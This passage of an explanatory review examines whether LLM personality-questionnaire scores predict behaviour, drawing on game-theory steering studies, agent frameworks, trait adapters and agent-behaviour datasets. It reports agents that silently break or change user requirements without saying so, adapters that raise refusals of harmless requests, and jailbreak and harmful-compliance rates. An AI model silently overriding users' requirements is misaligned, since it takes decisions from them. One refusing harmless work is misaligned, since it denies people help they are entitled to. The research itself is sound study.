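Always cooperating earns more than always defecting only against the last two opponents. Cooperating with an opponent who always defects just lets that opponent take advantage.

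The researchers first gave each model the BFI 20 times. They then had it play 100 games against each opponent with no mention of personality, and another 100 with its own five scores in the prompt. In the last experiment, they changed one of those scores to 1 or 5 and kept the other four the same.

All three models scored well above the human average of 3.66 on agreeableness, and their scores were almost identical. Their ordinary play was not.

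| Model | Agreeableness | Play with no personality in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.24 | Cooperated fairly often even with the defecting and random opponents |
| GPT-4o | 4.27 | Cooperated less with those two |
| GPT-5 | 4.27 | Cooperated much less than GPT-4o with the random opponent, and often defected in the final round |

GPT-5 gains by defecting in the final round because its opponent has no round left in which to retaliate. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten.

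Changing the agreeableness score in the prompt affected cooperation more than changing the score for any of the other four traits. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated less with all of them. Setting it to 5 made GPT-4o cooperate more with the defecting and random opponents, against which cooperating lowers a player's payoff the most.

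Just telling the models their own measured scores also increased cooperation. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the defecting and random opponents and earned fewer points as a result. GPT-5's cooperation rose to nearly 100 percent with the opponents that cooperate or reciprocate, but barely changed with the one that always defects.

High extraversion had some of the same effect as high agreeableness, making GPT-4o cooperate more with the opponent that always defects. In this setting, the word "extraversion" seems to suggest friendliness more than dominance.

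### Why an effect of steering is not a prediction

Like the status updates in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, these games show that a model can play the character its prompt describes. To show that a questionnaire score predicts behavior, researchers would have to keep the prompt the same and check whether models that score higher also cooperate more.

Sakai and colleagues' data give little reason to expect this. The three models' agreeableness scores were within 0.03 points of each other, so the scores can't account for the differences in the models' ordinary play. They also can't show that the questionnaire is useless, because a real test needs models with different scores. The steering experiment moved the score by more than three points, which is far more than these assistants differ from each other.

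Telling the models their own scores changed how they played. It should have made little difference if a score of 4.27 described a disposition that already governed the model's play. The models instead appear to have used the scores as new information about how to behave. A prompt giving the average human scores would have helped to show whether the numbers mattered or whether any mention of personality would have had the same effect.

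Sakai and colleagues argue that the models did more than obey the prompt, because they adapted their play to the opponent. But a model could adapt to its opponent while still playing the character the prompt describes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also lost this flexibility at the lowest agreeableness setting, where they defected against every opponent.

Other experiments confirm that steering works and that its effects depend on the task. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) describes an earlier version of the game in which researchers changed the internal activity of Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo model instead of its prompt. According to Sakai and colleagues' summary, higher agreeableness again led to more cooperation and more exploitation.

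In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents given high agreeableness reached consensus in 90 percent of discussions about how to survive an emergency, compared with 70 percent for agents given low agreeableness. The gap was larger for extraversion, at 80 versus 40 percent. In a refund dispute, highly agreeable agents reached agreement only 20 percent of the time, so the conflict in the task seems to have mattered more than the trait.

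*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) studies bargaining agents that must use a software tool to accept an offer. Agents told to be disagreeable kept making counteroffers but rarely accepted one. This differed from a flat refusal to agree, since Claude moved away from its opening offer in 36 percent of games when told to be disagreeable and in none when simply told never to accept. A single cooperation rate would hide this difference between negotiating and agreeing.

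*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, without steering, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did, which suggests that training is a major cause.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a similar spread in a game where agents decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute. With no manager and no communication, Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time, DeepSeek 64 percent, Grok 16 percent and Qwen 0 percent. A good agreeableness score would have to predict differences like these. Researchers could easily check this by giving the same models a questionnaire in separate conversations.

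### Agent systems that fill in a questionnaire

A model can also run inside an agent framework, software that may add memory, tools and planning. PTCBENCH, a study by Yu and colleagues of how imagined situations change personality scores, tested GPT-4o-mini alone and inside two frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen. In neutral conditions, agreeableness was almost the same with CAMEL (43.4 on a scale from 12 to 60) as for the model alone (44.0).

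The scores diverged when the prompt described a place or a life event. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points in some settings, such as at home. CAMEL's conscientiousness and extraversion generally fell by 4 to 6 points across locations. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, or about 1.7 points per item on a five-point scale. After an imagined job loss or graduation, AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by 16 to 18 points and its extraversion by nearly 10.

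These changes were measured only in questionnaire answers. The frameworks ran with their default settings, and each agent answered one item after another. A large drop in AutoGen's conscientiousness score therefore doesn't show that it would plan badly or leave work unfinished after reading about unemployment. The cause is also uncertain. The frameworks used the same underlying model, but each adds its own system prompt and way of handling the conversation, and either could have made the answers more sensitive to the imagined situation.

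### Training a model to be more or less agreeable

Adapters can change a model's traits, as prompts can. Each adapter in *Persona Cartography* (2026) is a small set of extra weights that raises or lowers one Big Five trait when added to a model. The researchers trained adapters for six instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

To make an adapter, the researchers wrote a short first-person description of someone high or low in the trait. A second model used the description to write pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers trained the adapter on these with DPO. They then fine-tuned it on text in which the model reflected on its own character and talked with itself. This training teaches the model both to describe itself as agreeable and to act agreeably. A match between its TRAIT score and its behavior therefore can't show that such scores predict behavior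 in models without this training.

The researchers tested most effects on behavior with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Raising it made jailbreaks succeed less often, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Adding an adapter for high conscientiousness preserved this reduction in jailbreaks with few additional refusals.

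This is the opposite of what we would expect if agreeableness mainly meant doing what the user asks. The description used in training covered trust, compliance, altruism and concern for others, and the last two seem to have mattered more for harmful requests. A higher agreeableness score after ordinary post-training could also go with more refusals, even though compliance is one of the trait's facets.

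The results for needless apology are harder to interpret. The researchers measured how often the model apologized when a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. The high-agreeableness adapter changed this rate, but a control adapter changed it almost as much. The control was trained the same way, but with a description that asked for no change in any of the five traits. Much of the apparent effect of agreeableness on apologies may therefore come from the training procedure rather than the trait.

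As a partial check on base models, the researchers averaged the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and added the adapters to the result. The adapters still worked on a blend of 75 percent base model and 25 percent instruction-tuned model. They worked less well on blends closer to the base model, but that may be because those blends couldn't answer the multiple-choice questions. The experiment tests how well the adapters transfer, so it doesn't show how agreeable the base model was to begin with.

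*Persona Cartography* also looks for traits that human questionnaires might miss. The researchers generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and simulated users. They then added 72 forced-choice questions, one at a time, to the end of each conversation. Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors: Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution. The factors had Cronbach's alphas from 0.72 to 0.87 and partly reappeared in other models.

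Initiative explained the most variation and, judging by its name, is the closest of the four factors to dominance. It could be a promising alternative to extraversion, which mixes taking charge with sociability, but it describes how one model's answers varied between conversations, so it may not distinguish one model from another. The researchers also trained adapters to raise and lower Initiative. The adapter meant to raise it succeeded, while the one meant to lower it had a weaker and less specific effect. Both lowered Epistemic Caution, so it may be hard to separate a change in Initiative from a change in how carefully the model qualifies its claims.

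### Agents at work, without steering

Very little research links unsteered agreeableness or dominance scores to negotiation, delegation, tool use or deference in tasks with many steps. The most direct evidence comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 records of agents doing tasks such as software engineering, research and customer dialogue, and analyzed a balanced sample of 27,803 from 80 models.

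A language model labeled what the agent did at each step, and a word-counting program measured the agent's language. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran the agent, the researchers kept only features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Of 318 features, 79 met these criteria and formed six factors: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

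The behavioral factors had an average absolute correlation of 0.11 with the models' self-reported Big Five scores, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Even extraversion and the energetic factor correlated at only 0.07 (p = 0.58). That correlation and p-value imply a sample of about 65 models. With that many models, unrelated measures would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10 by chance.

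This is stronger evidence against the questionnaires than a null result in a single game, because the agents' behavior was consistent enough to predict. A modest relationship is still possible, since with 65 models the 95 percent interval for the extraversion result would run from about −0.18 to 0.31. More importantly, none of the six factors is agreeableness or dominance, so an agent that defers to bad instructions could have the same six scores as one that challenges them.

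Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, study something closer to deference. They gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a simulated user and tools for searching the web, running code and asking the user questions. They classified each agent's behavior on 23 points, including when it asks for clarification and what it does if the user's requirements conflict. Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

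An agent that overrides a requirement without telling the user takes a decision away from that user, even if its reply is polite. Big Five questionnaires have no item about this behavior. Even when the researchers asked models directly how they usually behave, the answers matched the models' most common behavior on only about half of the 23 points. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, specific self-reports predicted behavior in a separate conversation better on some tasks than on others.

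Fine-tuning a model on another model's work, with either SFT or DPO, shifted its habits only slightly toward that model's. In Tulu 2, by contrast, SFT alone raised the agreeableness score by more than 20 points. The comparison is loose because Tulu 2 started from a base model, while the agents were already assistants, but it is another reason not to assume that a change in score brings an equal change in behavior.

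Even fewer studies include a base model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It uses the logit lens, a method that shows which answer a model would give if its processing stopped at an earlier layer. In the base model, the probability of cooperating passed 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 near the end, and stayed high in the final answer. The instruction-tuned model also leaned toward cooperation in its middle layers but shifted toward defection in the last layer.

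Post-training therefore seems to have made this model less cooperative, at least in this game, even though the same pair's agreeableness score on TRAIT rose by about 5 points. A higher agreeableness score after post-training is thus compatible with less cooperation, but this is only one pair, and no larger set of matched pairs yet shows which combination is typical. The base model's 0.99 could also partly reflect a preference for one answer label, which base models showed in the census survey.
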